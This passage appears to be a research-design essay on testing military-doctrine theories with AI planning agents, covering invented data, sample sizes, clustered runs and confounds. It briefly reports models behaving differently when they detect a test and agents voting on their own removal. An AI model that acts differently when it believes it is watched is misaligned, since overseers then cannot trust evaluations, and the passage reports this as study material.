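Units chose offense an average of 60 percent of the time in the eight cells with an exposed ally and 30 percent in the eight without one. This 30-point effect of position is what the structural explanation predicts. Units chose offense 50 percent of the time when the budget rewarded it and 40 percent when it did not, a 10-point effect that the interest explanation predicts. Both effects are the same size in every row.

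The training text also has an average effect of 10 points, since units with the confident text chose offense 50 percent of the time and units with the doubtful text 40 percent. This average is misleading because the text makes a difference of 20 points with the approval rule and none without it.

Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on another. Here the rule lowers the offensive share from 50 to 30 percent among units with the doubtful text and leaves it at 50 percent among the others. The interaction is the difference between those changes, (30 − 50) − (50 − 50) = −20 percentage points.

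The cultural explanation predicts that the two training texts will produce different doctrines only when the approval rule is imposed. Kier argues in *Imagining war* that French officers' low opinion of conscripts similarly led to a defensive doctrine only once the legislature had cut military service to one year. If so, researchers who never imposed the rule would find identical doctrines and might wrongly conclude that culture has no effect. If the confident text instead made units more offensive by the same amount with and without the rule, this would show that the training text matters, but it would not support Kier's theory in particular.

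None of the four factors explains why, in three of the four rows of invented data, 30 percent of units chose offense with no ally to rescue and nothing to gain. This might be because attackers face less uncertainty, as Posen argues, or because of something the model learned in its original training. Researchers could test between these explanations by varying how much the unit knows about the enemy's plans. If Posen's argument applies to AI planners, they should choose offense more often when the enemy is harder to predict.

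### How many cases are enough?

Suppose researchers want to be able to tell a 50 percent rate of offensive doctrines from a 60 percent rate. By convention, they accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference that does not exist and a 20 percent risk of missing one that does. The number of cases needed in each group is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384.

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 independent cases a group is a sensible target. In the worked example, each of the four factors divides the same 800 states into two groups of 400. The margin of error is about 7 points either way for one factor and about 14 points for the interaction, which compares four groups of 200. Detecting an interaction of 10 points would therefore take roughly four times as many states.

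In this calculation, each state counts as one case, however many answers the model gives about it. Running one state's file 390 times would show precisely what a model does with that file but almost nothing about what it does with others. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares this to having one person read 40 sentences, which yields 40 observations but only one participant.

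The formula for correlated forecasters also applies to repeated runs. If each state is run *m* times and the correlation between runs of the same state is *ρ*, dividing the total number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* gives the equivalent number of independent cases. Suppose researchers run 39 states ten times each and *ρ* is 0.5, another invented number. Their 390 answers are equivalent to 390/5.5, or about 71, independent cases. At that correlation, more runs of the same 39 states could never raise the number above 78.

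The problem is common in real studies. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, collected 8,830 answers to 350 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of only 0.171, but the full set was equivalent to 1,716 independent answers, so the reported margins of error were about 2.3 times too narrow. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by combining all the answers to a prompt and its paraphrases before comparing prompts. Jensen and colleagues also average within each scenario first. Their 380,000 answers come from only 151 scenarios, though giving every model the same scenarios makes comparisons between models more sensitive.

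Invented states count as separate cases only if they differ in terrain, neighbors and aims. Renaming a state's rivers does not create a new case, and researchers should group together states that share a template. Similarly, an experiment with 800 states and two model families can show how those two families differ, but for any claim about model families in general, its sample size is two.

### What would refute each explanation?

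| Explanation | Result that would count against it | What could imitate support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Units choose the same doctrines whichever one pays, and do not choose offense more often when the enemy is harder to predict | An instruction to seek money, or the role of an ambitious official |
| Cultural | Models with clearly different beliefs respond to the approval rule in the same way | A training text that simply recommends a doctrine, or a side effect of training |
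| Structural | Units choose the same doctrines whatever the state's position | Wording that makes a position sound like a loss, or a situation that the model recognizes from a textbook |

These results would count as evidence only if the units had understood the file and the models had absorbed the texts. Researchers could check this by asking, in a separate conversation, which doctrine would have raised the unit's budget or whether a force that waits for approval can attack. They would also need enough cases to rule out a modest effect. Excluding a difference of more than 5 points would take about 770 states in each group, even if the observed difference was zero.

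A failed prediction about AI-run forces would refute only the extended theory. If AI planners ignored their budgets, for example, Van Evera's original claim about artillery officers could still be right. Support for one explanation doesn't refute the others either. In the invented data, all three are partly right, and position matters most.

Researchers should publish their predictions and methods of analysis before they run the tests. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that answers from language models are so easy to collect that researchers can try many prompts and settings, which makes chance findings more likely. Publishing first would also keep a theory's supporters from adding conditions once they know the results.

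### Instructions, roles and tests

Instructions can easily produce what looks like self-interest. In its prompt for a simulated bureau director, *PoliticalSim* (2026) states that promotion depends on how much service the bureau delivers, adds "The more, the better," and mentions that leftover money can pay for better offices. An agent that then asks for a large budget is following its instructions. In a doctrine experiment, the file should state how the ministry funds its planning units as a plain fact, without suggesting that the unit should care.

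In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that shared a simulated lake voted on whether to remove members of their community. They accepted their own removal 4 percent of the time when resources were plentiful and 34 percent when scarcity was fatal. A short note about duty to the community and one about acting in one's own interest moved votes in opposite directions. Researchers could add similar notes to some of the files. If an instruction to serve the state removed the effect of the unit's budget, a government could correct the bias just by adding that instruction.

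A model's role-play can look like the effect of culture. In one of Payne's simulated nuclear crises, a model playing a leader called Premier Beta wrote that "my reputation is built on challenging the established order". The prompt had given the leader a personality, so the sentence is weak evidence about the model's own beliefs. Test prompts should therefore give a planning unit a job but no personality.

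The wording of a threat can produce what looks like a structural effect. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* found that models took more risks in military scenarios when they seemed to be losing than when they seemed to be ahead, and that the pattern was strongest in Claude 4. A file about a declining state probably contains many words for loss, so a model might plan an offensive in response to those words rather than to the state's prospects. To test this, researchers could word the same facts as gains or as losses, for example by writing in some files that the state will keep 60 of its 100 divisions and in others that it will lose 40.

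Any of the results could change if the model detects that it is being tested. After one sentence about alignment changed which factors mattered in ratings of war, Chupilkin recommended varying whether a test is disclosed. Half the files could mention a test, and the other half could look like ordinary ministry work. If position mattered much less in the files that mentioned a test, the experiment would reveal little about how the model plans in normal use.

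A model may also recognize the theory behind the test. Posen's and Kier's arguments are widely discussed, and a model that has learned them might write the plan that Posen expects from a general staff. This would look like support for the interest explanation, even though the model had only repeated an argument it had learned. Using the belief about human approval should make recognition less likely, because fewer authors have written about it than about conscripts. The files should also avoid the theories' own terms, and the researchers should ask each model afterward what it thought the study was about.

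### From laboratory tests to real forces

The table ranks the main predictions from the easiest to test to the hardest.

| Prediction | What a test would need |
|---|---|
| Doctrine changes when the model family is replaced | Several existing families and many invented states |
| Doctrine follows the state's position | The same, with more than one wording of each file |
| Doctrine follows the unit's budget | The same, with controls for instructions and roles |
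| Models with different beliefs respond differently to the same rule | Fine-tuning on several texts for each belief |
| Ministers fail to notice that an AI's plan no longer suits the threat | Human participants |
| Rivals with the same model start with similar doctrines and later diverge | Many long-running groups of agents |
| A group keeps its doctrine after all of its members have been replaced | Many long-running groups of agents |
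| War eliminates bad doctrines, and states copy the winner's | Real forces, with limited help from simulations |
| Secrecy lets a force's doctrine drift away from policy | Real forces |

Researchers could test the first five predictions now. To test the one about ministers, they could give former officials an AI's plan that no longer fits the threat and vary how long the officials have to study it. The civilian side of the structural explanation depends on how officials respond, which an experiment on AI agents alone would not measure.

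Researchers could also test whether rival forces that use the same model start with similar doctrines. America's Defense Llama and a Chinese military model called ChatBIT both began as versions of Meta's Llama, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). ChatBIT's reported uses are open-source intelligence and military communication, so the pair is not yet evidence about doctrine. But researchers could train one copy of Llama on published American military writing and another on Chinese military writing, then compare the doctrines they propose for the same fictional states.

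It is harder to find out whether such rivals would stay alike. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, divided eight copies of a model into two groups with different private instructions about how to spend a budget. After 30 rounds of conversation within the groups, the copies answered an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers had shifted more than those of copies that had the same instructions but no conversations. The extra shift was small, about 0.18 points per trait. Agents that wrote just as much on their own also shifted, by about three-quarters as much, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. So a planner's answers may drift just because it has been working for a long time.

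Zheng and colleagues conclude that a group of agents that have talked to one another counts as a single case, however many agents it contains. A study of lasting habits would therefore need about 390 separate staffs for each condition, not 390 agents. Each of their eight-agent runs took about 960 calls to the model. At that rate, 800 staffs of the same size, enough for two conditions, would need roughly 770,000 calls, about twice the number of answers in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. That is expensive but possible, though staffs that run for simulated years would cost far more.

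Long-running groups would also allow a better test of culture. Researchers could replace the agents one at a time with fresh copies that have no memory of earlier work. If the group kept its doctrine after the last original member had gone, and fresh copies working alone chose a different one, the group would have passed on a belief its members did not start with. The researchers would also have to remove the group's written manuals, because otherwise the newcomers might only be following instructions.

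Simulated wars can eliminate doctrines that lose, but the simulation's designers decide what makes a doctrine lose. Armies have also learned from real wars they did not fight in, as Miller found with the US Army's manuals of 1941 and 1976. Many militaries would probably learn from a war between two AI-run forces in the same way, and they might copy the winner's AI model along with its methods. No experiment can establish in advance which lessons they would draw.

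Secrecy is difficult to reproduce in an experiment because participants have little to hide. In a real force, officers might conceal a plan's weaknesses from ministers, suppliers might conceal how they had trained the model, and each state would have to guess which model its rival was using. An AI-run force could save every draft and every rejected option, leaving a much fuller record than the German general staff did. But a government that keeps its war plans secret would probably keep those records secret too, perhaps for decades.
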